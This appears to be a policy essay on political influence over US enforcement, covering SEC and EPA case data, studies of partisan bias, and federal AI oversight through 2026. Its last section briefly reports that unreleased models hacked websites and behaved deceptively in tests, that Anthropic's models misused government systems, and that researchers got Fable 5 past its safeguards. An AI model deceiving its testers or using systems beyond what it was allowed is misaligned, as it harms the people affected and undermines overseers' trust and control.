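The SEC's leaders dispute that fewer cases mean weaker enforcement. In its results for fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026) accused its previous leadership of an "unprecedented rush" to file before the inauguration and of pursuing headlines and case volume. It singled out 95 cases since fiscal 2022 against firms that had failed to keep records of staff messages on unapproved channels, and 13 cases about registration by crypto firms and the definition of a securities dealer. It said none of these cases had identified direct harm to investors, and that fraud cases, which it now prioritises, can take two years or more to produce results.

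Some of the decline reflects this choice. The SEC disowned 108 cases, while standalone actions fell by 196 between fiscal 2024 and 2026. If the SEC had brought all 108 in fiscal 2024, they would account for 55 percent of the fall. The true share is lower because it brought them over several years.

If the SEC had moved its effort from minor violations to serious fraud, the number of serious cases should have held steady or grown. Public-company cases involving misleading financial reports or disclosures instead fell by more than 60 percent, from about 22 of 56 to eight of 16 in fiscal 2026. Their share rose from 39 percent to half, which Randall describes as consistent with the SEC's priorities. Accounting and auditing cases fell by 68 percent in calendar 2025, to ten, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. Insider trading fits the SEC's account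 better. Huffman and colleagues estimate that it made up about 22 percent of all actions between April and June 2026, or roughly 13 cases, compared with none in the same months of 2025.

Randall reports that the median public-company settlement also fell, from $4 million to $1 million, and that only 63 percent of settling defendants had to pay anything, compared with an average of 92 percent between fiscal 2017 and 2025. This does not fit well with a switch to fewer but bigger cases. But the SEC's leaders also object to record-setting penalties, so a small payment may reflect their views on punishment rather than the seriousness of the offence. The totals also do not show how strong the evidence was in each case, or whether the SEC could have won at trial.

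Foreign bribery is a clearer example of a deliberate change. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribes to foreign officials. The SEC also enforces the Act. Randall reports that fiscal 2026 was the first year since the database began in which the SEC brought no public-company cases under the Act. Such cases had averaged 10 percent of the annual total since fiscal 2017.

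These counts don't show whether companies now break securities law more often, because fraud is hidden until someone finds it. A fall this steep within months of a change of leadership is unlikely to come from companies breaking the law less, but a slower decline over several years would be much harder to interpret.

### Suits filed and cases closed at the EPA

The EPA and its critics have used different counts, the EPA to argue that its enforcement has risen and its critics to argue that it has collapsed. The Justice Department filed 16 civil suits on the EPA's behalf in the year after the January 2025 inauguration, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term*. The group, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, calls this a historic low. The comparable figures were 67 in Biden's first year and 86 in the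 first year of Trump's first term (Reilly 2026, *Watchdog*). The 2025 figure was also 87 percent lower than in the first year of Obama's second term.

As at the SEC, the president's party does not explain all of the variation in case counts. The first Trump administration filed more suits in its first year than the Biden administration did. The two settled almost the same number, 115 and 112, before the figure fell to 40 in 2025.

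The EPA replied with its own statistics in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* (2026), the agency had concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, and carried out more than 8,300 inspections. Jeffrey Hall, who heads the agency's enforcement office, said it wants to bring companies into compliance quickly and is less interested in maximising penalties.

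Both sets of figures can be accurate, because a filed suit is a new case, while a concluded case may have begun years earlier under different leadership. Fiscal 2025 also included almost 16 weeks of the Biden administration. Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA enforcement under Obama, analysed the agency's data and credited the Biden EPA with 93 percent of the year's civil penalties and court-ordered or agreed clean-up measures, and with 99 percent of the penalties won in court.

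The EPA closed more cases but started far fewer of the large ones that go to court. The great majority of the 2,127 must have been administrative cases, which the agency handles without going to court. The Environmental Integrity Project agrees that the EPA settled more of these between the inauguration and the end of September 2025 than in the same months under Biden or in Trump's first term. But two requirements, on industrial risk-management plans and drinking water systems, accounted for nearly 40 percent of these settlements. Cases over breaches of pollution limits and permits did not increase, and administrative penalties totalled about $41 million, compared with $49 million in the same months of 2021.

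Unlike the SEC, the EPA publishes lists of known violators, which offer some evidence on compliance. The Environmental Integrity Project found that at the end of January 2026, almost 700 facilities had high-priority violations of air pollution law dating back almost three years. Only 12 percent of them had faced any enforcement action in the past year, as had only 2 percent of the more than 3,000 facilities with long-running, significant violations of the Clean Water Act. The low number of suits was clearly not due to a shortage of violators. The group did not give the same percentages for earlier years, so it is unclear how much of this backlog is new.

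### When experienced staff leave

A new administration also changes who does the work. *Controlling Agency Choke Points*, by Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker, followed 866 career executives who led work on 957 rules between 1995 and 2013. It used the contacts that agencies list for each major rule they are writing to check every six months whether the same person was still in charge. After a change of party in the White House, an executive was about 40 percent more likely in any given period to stop leading a rule before it was finished. The estimates imply that executives who had donated to the party out of power left at more than twice the rate of their colleagues after such a change, though these donors made up only about 4 percent of the data.

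Some of these executives left before a new president took office. Departures also rose in election years when the sitting president was unpopular, and when private-sector wages were growing. A president can gain control of important career posts without pushing anyone out, because each departure lets the new leadership promote someone more sympathetic.

The study is limited as evidence on enforcement because it covers people who write rules, not those who bring cases. Also, an executive who stopped working on a rule might have moved to another job in the same agency. Doherty and colleagues advise caution because only two changes of party, in 2001 and 2009, fell within the period.

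The SEC's recent staff losses are more directly relevant. Its enforcement division lost 18 percent of its workforce in fiscal 2025, including many senior lawyers and accountants, according to a report by Congress's audit office that King & Spalding cites. If cases had fallen only in proportion to staff, the 431 standalone actions of fiscal 2024 would have dropped to about 353, but they dropped to 235. However, losing a senior lawyer who can run a complex investigation may reduce an agency's case count more than losing a new recruit, so the staff losses could explain more than an 18 percent drop in cases.

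Turnover in the SEC's enforcement leadership added to the disruption. Margaret Ryan became director of enforcement in September 2025 and resigned in March 2026. An acting director filled in until the SEC appointed David Woodcock in April. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of the new policies because they came at the same time.

The SEC has since started hiring again. WilmerHale reports that the agency's leaders regard fiscal 2026 as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities. If fraud cases take two years or more, as the SEC says, many that the new recruits begin now will not be ready until around the next presidential election.

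## Studies that isolate party ties and donations

The fall in SEC cases under Atkins could have benefited all companies equally or mainly the president's friends, and case counts don't show which. Comparing donors with non-donors doesn't show this either, because large companies donate more, attract more inspectors and hire better lawyers. The better studies use an event that changes a company's political ties without changing its conduct, such as a close election.

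### Firms on the same side as the SEC

*Partisan bias in securities enforcement*, by Steel, starts with a model of two officials. A career staff member wants the largest possible penalties and is the only one who can propose a case. A political appointee also likes penalties but prefers to spare companies that support her party, and she can veto the case. A staff member who expects a veto can drop the case or ask for a penalty small enough for the appointee to accept, so she may never have to use her veto. Bias can therefore reduce either the number of cases against allied companies or the size of their penalties, depending on the maximum penalty available.

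To test this, Steel tracked the partisanship of companies that the SEC investigated or charged under several presidents. Control of the SEC changed hands only after fairly close presidential elections, so the work of its investigators probably did not cause the changes. If the SEC brings fewer cases overall after a Republican win, but cases against Republican-leaning firms fall further than cases against Democratic-leaning ones, the overall decline cannot explain the difference. The method could still mislead if the new leaders had lost interest in an industry whose firms mostly lean Republican. Steel checked for this and for effects of geography, policy priorities and strategic timing by staff, and judged all of them implausible explanations.

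Steel found that a firm's alignment with the party in control had little effect, if any, on investigations, which career staff could open without asking an appointee. At the enforcement stage, a typical rise in alignment after a change of control made a case 19.2 or 23 percent less likely, depending on the specification, for a firm that would otherwise have had even odds of facing one. Monetary sanctions fell by only about 3 percent, and in some versions of the analysis that drop could not be distinguished from zero.

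The results are consistent with neutral staff and biased appointees, but Steel's finding on investigations comes from the presidential handover from Bush to Obama, and the one on enforcement comes mainly from the handover from Obama to Trump. The contrast may therefore reflect the period rather than the stage. Engelberg, Henriksson, Manela and colleagues (2023), in *The Partisanship of Financial Regulators*, found that partisanship among SEC commissioners reached an all-time high in the 2010s, as more partisan commissioners replaced less partisan ones.

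Pandey, Shen and Wu (2024), in *Partisan Regulatory Actions*, found almost the opposite pattern. They classified 2,143 large companies by the party that received more of the chief executive's personal donations, and the SEC by the party of most of its commissioners. Between 2001 and 2015, the SEC was about 17 percent more likely to investigate companies aligned with the other party, an increase of one percentage point on an average annual rate of 5.8 percent. It was no more likely to bring a public enforcement action against them over accounting or auditing. The opposing-party companies that did face such an action paid slightly more in some categories, but only under one of two ways of classifying firms.

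Pandey and colleagues argue that this bias wastes the SEC's resources. Later corrections suggest that companies on the other political side were no more likely to misreport their accounts, but investigations of them were less likely to lead to an enforcement action. According to a summary published by Simon Business School, the career staff who run investigations notice partisanship at the top and respond to it in the hope of promotion. If so, a rule that lets staff open cases without permission will not fully keep politics out of the decision to open one.

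The two studies may not conflict over enforcement actions, because Pandey and colleagues' data end before the transition that produced most of the effect Steel found. Their disagreement about investigations is harder to explain, since both cover the change from Bush to Obama. Pandey and colleagues put companies whose chief executives donated nothing in the same group as the SEC's allies, and companies with non-donating executives may face fewer investigations for other reasons. But the gap was still 0.9 percentage points when they compared each company with itself in other years, so the grouping probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

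### The politics of career staff

Protecting staff from appointees does not remove the staff's own politics. Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura (2026) found in *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* that Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one among SEC attorneys between 1996 and 2023, and held a majority under every president. In cases from 2002 to 2023, the identity of the supervising attorney explained 18 to 28 percent of the variation in monetary sanctions, compared with 6 to 9 percent for the chair and the regional office together.

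When the SEC supervisor and the defendant leaned towards different parties, the case was 3 percentage points less likely to end in dismissal and 7 points more likely to bring a monetary sanction. Sanctions were also $10.7 million higher on average. The SEC assigns cases by location, expertise and workload, and once Chen and colleagues adjusted for these, the political match between supervisor and defendant appeared random. Share prices fell by similar amounts in matched and mismatched cases when the misconduct first became public, which suggests that investors did not see the mismatched cases as more serious. Chen and colleagues think the bias may be unconscious, and they do not rule out unmeasured differences between the cases.

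If every supervisor were a Democrat or a Republican, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one, random assignment would give Republican defendants a supervisor from the other party 80 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for Democratic defendants. Unlike an enforcement swing, this tilt is lasting, and stronger protection for career staff would preserve it.

### Who can authorise a subpoena

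The SEC has since given its politically appointed commissioners more control over investigations. In 2009 it let its enforcement director issue formal orders of investigation, which allow staff to send subpoenas. The number of orders rose from 233 to 496 in the first year, according to Pryor Cashman's *SEC Rescinds Enforcement Director's Authority to Issue Formal Orders of Investigation*. The commissioners took that power back in March 2025 in a 2–1 party-line vote, according to Morrison Foerster's *Take it to the Top*.

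The SEC defended the change by saying that its enforcement division had worked without this delegated power for 40 years. Cooley PubCo's *SEC approval needed for formal orders of investigation* (2025) notes that staff can still investigate informally and ask for documents. The arrangement now resembles the FTC's, where commissioners must authorise compulsory demands. Steel's finding of little bias in opening investigations comes from a period when staff were gaining independence, so it is weak evidence about how the SEC works today.

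Investors seem to have expected the change to help the president's supporters. Hafeez, Tosun and Eshraghi (2026), in *The Market Value of Political Alignment*, compared the share prices of 766 companies around the announcement. Companies with Republican-leaning chief executives gained 0.7 percent relative to the market by the third day after it, while those with Democratic-leaning ones had no significant loss. Hafeez and colleagues put the gain at about $139 million per company, based on the mean company value of almost $20 billion. At the median value, it would be about $39 million.

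A trade dispute was also moving share prices that month, though the result held without the industries most exposed to it. The gain was larger for Republican-leaning firms with a higher predicted risk of misconduct, which fits the idea that investors expected leniency from the SEC. However, share prices reflect investors' expectations, so they don't show whether the SEC was in fact more lenient.

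### Donors whose candidate barely won

Heitz and colleagues studied EPA enforcement of air pollution law and donations from companies' political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies legally support candidates. Companies can't choose who wins a very close race, so the researchers used a close-election design, which compares companies whose favoured candidate narrowly won with companies whose candidate narrowly lost. Their data cover House and Senate races between 1980 and 2010 with a winning margin below 5 percentage points. Donors backed an average of almost seven candidates in such races per election cycle, so the researchers measured a company's connections by the share of those candidates who won.

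Across 4,805 firm-years (one company observed for one year), well-connected companies faced about as many investigations as others but fewer penalties and smaller fines. Total fines were about 4.4 percent lower when the share of a company's candidates who won was one standard deviation (about 32 percentage points) higher. By the same estimate, a company whose candidates all won would pay about 13 percent less than one whose candidates all lost. These percentages are rough because at least three-quarters of firm-years had no penalty. The estimates combine a lower chance of any fine with smaller fines for the companies that did pay.

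Cleaner factories do not explain the result. Air monitors within two miles of the companies' plants recorded similar pollution whether or not the companies were politically connected, apart from weak evidence of higher carbon monoxide near the connected companies' plants. A company's penalties also rose after a politician it had supported lost office.

Heitz and colleagues conclude that the EPA is more lenient towards companies with ties to winning Republicans, but their evidence for a difference between the parties is weak. The estimated effects of Republican ties on the number of penalties and on fines both fall just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The estimated effect of Democratic ties on fines is about as large as the Republican one, but less precise.

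The evidence on which politicians matter is stronger. Companies did better when the winning candidates they backed were senior, belonged to the majority party, or sat on committees that oversee the EPA or its budget. This is the kind of influence Weingast and Moran described at the FTC. The comparison controls for anything that affects all companies in a given year, including who is president, so a law that limited the president's power over the EPA might not prevent this influence.

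Studies of the SEC reach similar conclusions but are less able to rule out coincidence. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Companies choose their own connections, so those that lobby might also have better lawyers and accountants. But general differences in quality between companies do not easily explain why donations to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC, and payments to lobbyists who had worked there, were more effective than other political spending.

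In *Negation of Sanctions*, Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2022) studied executives implicated in fraud, which avoids the most obvious problem of comparing guilty executives with innocent ones. Those who had made political contributions received lighter civil and criminal sanctions, and the SEC took longer to resolve their cases. Some of the penalty also shifted from the executive to the company, so shareholders paid for a fraud that may already have cost them money.

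One study contradicts this picture of agencies that go easy on connected firms. SEC staff send companies comment letters to question disclosures in their filings. Pandey and colleagues report in their literature review that Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) found politically connected companies received more of this scrutiny. They also cite a later reply by Hutton, Shu and Zheng, who attribute the finding to the SEC's decision to publish these letters from 2004. If Hutton and colleagues are right, connections may help firms less where outsiders can check what staff did. But an agency could send a firm many letters and still decline to fine it, so this finding does not refute the studies of penalties.

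### Lobbying that starts with an investigation

Political spending can also be a response to enforcement. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* followed companies over nearly two decades and found that their lobbying spending rose by about 32 percent after the SEC began investigating them. To check that the investigations caused the increase, the study used SEC investigations that covered much of an industry at once and differences in backlogs between the SEC's regional offices, both of which have little to do with an individual company's behaviour. The result held with both methods.

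The evidence that PAC donations also rose was weaker, but companies did redirect donations towards incumbents, party leaders and committee leaders. About half of all SEC investigations involved a company that lobbied, more than double the rate of lobbying among companies in general.

This makes simple comparisons unreliable in both directions. Companies in trouble spend more, so lobbying may seem to attract enforcement even if it helps prevent it. Conversely, any list of companies with federal cases, including cases an agency later dropped, will contain many political donors even if their donations had no effect.

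### Leniency without a donation

An agency may also be lenient because of where a company operates. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Do Battleground States Get a Break from Regulators?* describes Gulen and Myers's study of the Clean Water Act. They compared 11,398 similar facilities near the borders between battleground states, which either party could win in a presidential election, and other states. Many of the facilities faced each other across a river. Between 1976 and 2014, the chance that the EPA would find a facility in violation in a given year was 11.3 percent in battleground states and 23.7 percent elsewhere.

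After Gulen and Myers controlled for the local economy, industry trends and permanent differences between states, the gap was at most 6.9 percentage points. Violation findings also fell when a state became a battleground and rose when it stopped being one. The president's party made little difference, and the gap was no larger in election years. Gulen and Myers suspect that presidents want to avoid economic harm to important voters, but they did not identify who softened enforcement or how.

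The study also shows a limit of the other studies. Comparing donors with non-donors would not reveal leniency that benefits every facility in Ohio or Florida, and changing the party in power would not end that leniency.

### Public Citizen's list of dropped cases

The advocacy group Public Citizen tracks federal investigations, lawsuits and other enforcement actions that the second Trump administration inherited. In *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, Claypool (2026) reports that the administration cancelled or froze 159 actions against 166 corporations in its first year. He found that 55 of the corporations had ties to the administration, including 31 that had donated to Trump's inauguration or his White House ballroom.

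Public Citizen is not neutral. It campaigns against what it calls corporate lawbreaking. In November 2026, it was among the nonprofits that sued OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop them from developing more advanced AI models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Its list is still a useful record of what agencies dropped. Claypool warns that the data are incomplete, that an investigation does not prove a violation, and that a different administration might not have brought a case either.

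Some of the ties are weak. One company is on the list because people trade Trump's digital collectibles on its platform. The founder of another bought $100 million of shares in Trump's media company in the month after the SEC dropped its case. The purchase might have been a reward, but it was not yet a tie when the SEC made its decision.

Two cases also account for 79 percent of the $3.1 billion in penalties that Claypool says companies avoided. In one, the SEC dropped an appeal seeking $1.95 billion from Ripple, a crypto company that donated to the inauguration, and accepted $125 million. The SEC might have lost that appeal. The other was a presidential pardon, which no reform of an enforcement agency would have prevented.

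Even if every donation had come first, the number of donors on the list would not establish favouritism. If 498 corporations had pending cases when Trump took office, for example, then the administration dropped or froze cases against exactly a third of them. Whether the 31 donors in that third suggest favouritism would depend on how many of the 498 had donated.

| Donors among the 498 | Donors with a dropped or frozen case | Non-donors with a dropped or frozen case | Who fared better |
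|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 of 50 (62%) | 135 of 448 (30%) | Donors |
| 93 | 31 of 93 (33%) | 135 of 405 (33%) | Neither |
| 155 | 31 of 155 (20%) | 135 of 343 (39%) | Non-donors |

Some donors' cases continued, though Claypool does not say how many. Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to the inauguration and still faced FTC antitrust suits six months into the term, according to Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement*.

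That earlier study does give a starting total for technology companies, 104 of which faced at least 142 federal actions when Trump took office. Agencies dropped or halted 47 of these actions within six months. Almost half of the 47 were against cryptocurrency companies. The SEC had changed its policy towards that whole industry, so firms that gave nothing benefited too. The industry's money may have helped bring about the change, but comparing individual donors could not show that. Public Citizen also puts the technology sector's political spending at $1.2 billion, but $352 million of it came from Elon Musk, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical company gave.

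A single enforcement decision is hard to interpret. In May 2025, the Labor Department closed investigations into possible wage violations at Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, and at two other firms, Upwork and HireArt. Scale AI had given $125,000 to the inauguration, and one of its former executives had a White House post. Public Citizen lists no ties for the other two firms. The department may have ignored the donation, or the other firms may have benefited from a favour to Scale AI. A few days earlier, the department had also stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on who counts as an employee, which could explain all three closures.

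A fairer test would take every case pending under the same law at the same agency, record the donations made before each decision, and compare the outcomes. It would also have to control for company size and for the strength of each case, which outsiders rarely know.

### Which decisions to insulate

Rules that protect only the opening of an investigation would miss much of the problem. Steel and Heitz et al. both found leniency later, in the decision to bring a case or in the penalty. An agency whose staff can investigate anyone will still favour the president's allies if appointees can quietly close those cases or settle them for small penalties.

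Pandey and colleagues' results suggest that the opening stage still needs protection, and a decision's visibility may matter as much as its stage. They found bias in investigations, which are usually secret, but not in whether the SEC brought a public accounting case. Steel's results on enforcement actions, which are public, may still fit this pattern, because when the SEC spares an ally there is no action for the public to see. One remedy would be to make agencies record and eventually publish their reasons for closing a serious case. Moving the decision to close a case to career staff would help less, because Chen and colleagues found that staff have political leanings of their own.

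The measured effects are small compared with a general fall in enforcement. The company in the earlier deterrence example complies if its chance of a fine is above 10 percent. Under a strict administration, that chance is 20 percent. If political alignment reduced it by 23 percent, Steel's higher estimate, it would be 15.4 percent and the company would still comply. The company would also still comply if the fine were 4.4 percent smaller. It would stop complying if a lax administration cut the chance to 2 percent.

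Pandey and colleagues' evidence on behaviour is consistent with this. Companies were no more likely to misreport when the party they were aligned with controlled the SEC, perhaps because the limitation period could outlast that control. But a small average favour can hide large favours to a few companies, and even a small favour is unfair to competitors who pay in full.

Most of the data are also old. Heitz and colleagues' data end in 2010 because a Supreme Court decision that year led to super PACs, a new kind of political fund that made it harder to trace donors' money to particular politicians. Pandey and colleagues' data end in 2015, and Steel's enforcement result depends mainly on the start of Trump's first term. All three studies cover a time when presidents had less direct control over independent agencies, so they may understate how much favouritism is possible now.

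## The record of federal AI oversight since 2023

Federal officials have made too few decisions about AI developers to allow the statistical comparisons that researchers have done on the SEC and the EPA. But the record is short enough for this section to go through it step by step and identify which power officials used and who could undo the result.

| Date | Step | Power used | Who could reverse it |
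|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report to the government | Defense Production Act | Any later president |
| September 2024 | FTC announces five AI cases, including Rytr's | Ban on deceptive practices | Commissioners or a court |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Presidential order | Any later president |
| June 2025 | Commerce Department turns its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Control over its own organisation | Any later commerce secretary |
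| September 2025 | FTC questions seven companies about companion chatbots | Power to demand information for studies | Commissioners |
| December 2025 | FTC sets aside the Rytr order | Power to reopen its own orders | Later commissioners, probably only through a new case |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump creates a voluntary review of new frontier models | Presidential order | Trump or any later president |
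| June 12, 2026 | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Export control law | Commerce secretary, president or a court |
| June 26, 2026 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | None | OpenAI, at its own risk |
| October 14, 2026 | FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Civil investigative demands | Commissioners, or a court that refuses to enforce them |

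None of these steps needed a new act of Congress, and officials could reverse all of them without one.

### The first reversals, 2023 to 2025

Oversight of frontier developers began in July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks. Eight more joined them in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). No agency could fine a company just for breaking such a promise, although the FTC might have treated a false one as deception.

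In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that made some AI reporting compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supply, to direct the Commerce Department to collect reports, including safety test results, from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

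A second Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, extended export controls to more chips and to the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers that make up a model and let others run a copy). The Commerce Department issued it in Biden's last week in office. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says that Trump rescinded the rule immediately, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The second account matches what Commerce announced in May 2025, when it told staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal repeal. The licence requirement therefore remained in the regulations, and a company that read only those would have thought it still applied.

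The AI Safety Institute survived under another name. Biden's Commerce Department created it in late 2023 to test models and write guidance, but it had no power to block a release. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission centred on national security and American competitiveness. Much of the practical work continued. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes nearly two years of the company's joint testing with government partners before model releases.

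The change at the FTC was also narrower than the Rytr reversal suggests. The other four cases announced in September 2024 concerned familiar deception, such as a "robot lawyer" that could not do a lawyer's work and schemes that promised easy income from AI-run online shops. Commissioners from both parties supported them. Under Ferguson, the FTC finalised its order against the robot lawyer's maker, DoNotPay, in February 2025. That September it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who treat chatbots as companions. The inquiry was a study, so the FTC did not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. A later commission can use the answers to build cases or ignore them.

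The law firm Paul, Weiss says the government took a "totally hands-off approach" to federal regulation for more than a year before June 2026. That fairly describes how the government treated new frontier model releases, but it is too strong for consumer protection.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The federal approach to frontier models changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the order gave national security officials until August 1 to decide how to identify "covered frontier models" and to set up a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to them for 30 days before release. The text was almost identical to a draft that Trump had declined to sign as too regulatory, according to *Trump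 Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, which says the main difference was that the draft set the access period at 90 days.

Anthropic released two models on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

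At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

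The administration blames Anthropic for the export controls, which it presents as a last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken seriously a request to fix the problem and could have avoided the controls by engaging more (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw the model and that the technique could make a cyberweapon work.

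Anthropic denies refusing anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no technical details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The company also disputes the danger. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

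These tests are the most specific public evidence on the danger, but Anthropic ran them and had an obvious interest in the result. They also took place after the order, so officials who heard on a Friday that someone had bypassed a powerful hacking tool's safeguards did not have the results. Acting first could have been reasonable, even if the reported bypass later proved minor. It is harder to see why the officials could not send Anthropic the details with the demand.

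Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that, by Anthropic's count, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this extended existing cooperation. But an agency that can halt and restore a company's sales has a great deal of leverage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the agency could use it to extract concessions that have little to do with safety.

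OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had asked for the limit, and OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

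### Licensing without a licensing law

The June 2 order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the government has built a licensing system anyway. He calls it "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and makes the full case in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, but officials now judge whether a model is safe enough, decide who gets early access and tell the company when it can release the model. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer would be unwise to treat the government's next request as optional.

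Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued when Trump signed the order that it really set up an involuntary preapproval regime, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Lutnick used similar language when he lifted the controls, saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

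The description fits what happened in June and July better than it fits the law. A licensing statute would specify which models need approval, what they must pass and how a company can appeal. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or who may see it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical tests should stay classified, but argues that officials could still publish which kinds of capability bring a model under review, the standard of evidence, and how the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision.

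Secrecy also makes neglect and favouritism hard to detect. If the government quickly clears a dangerous model from a friendly company, nobody outside government can compare the decision with a published standard. Conner gives a more partisan example: officials let one party's national committee use a powerful new model before an election and keep it from the other party's.

The legal basis for the June 12 order was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for particular exports and takes effect without public comment. The department had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes, but it had never used export controls to limit access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the approach was at least plausible, because the regulations cover information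 needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include such information.

Other lawyers found large gaps. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, one of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

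No court settled the question before the controls ended. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order, but a judge may now find the case moot. An article in the legal publication Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without plausible statutory backing. But eighteen days is a short time in litigation, and Anthropic had strong reasons to negotiate with the officials who could restore its sales. Companies have more protection at the FTC, where they can keep selling a product while contesting a demand for documents.

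### A new FTC investigation and a new task force

The next shift came after developers disclosed that unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests. On September 29 the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The tone changed within two weeks. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, with Ferguson as one of its chairs. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the force said that every AI company must report incidents immediately and fix them.

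The FTC had by then confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). On October 14 it sent both companies civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) attributes these details to an unnamed source, who said that other AI organisations would receive demands later. Also on October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its claims about chatbot safety.

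The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its planned share offering, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The timing could have hurt the company, but there is no evidence that the FTC chose it for that reason.

Less than a year earlier, also under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC had cancelled the Rytr order, partly to avoid burdening AI innovation. Ferguson could defend both decisions, because the new investigation could concern what the developers told the public about safety, not what other people did with their tools. The demands also impose no penalty, and the FTC has accused neither company of breaking the law.

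### Why the administration changed course

Party control cannot explain these changes, because this swing happened in the middle of a presidential term. The same Republican president revoked Biden's reporting requirements and then allowed his commerce secretary, Lutnick, to take two models off the market, which Biden never attempted. Lutnick ran the Commerce Department throughout, and the main statutes behind the 2026 actions, the FTC Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, predate the change of approach.

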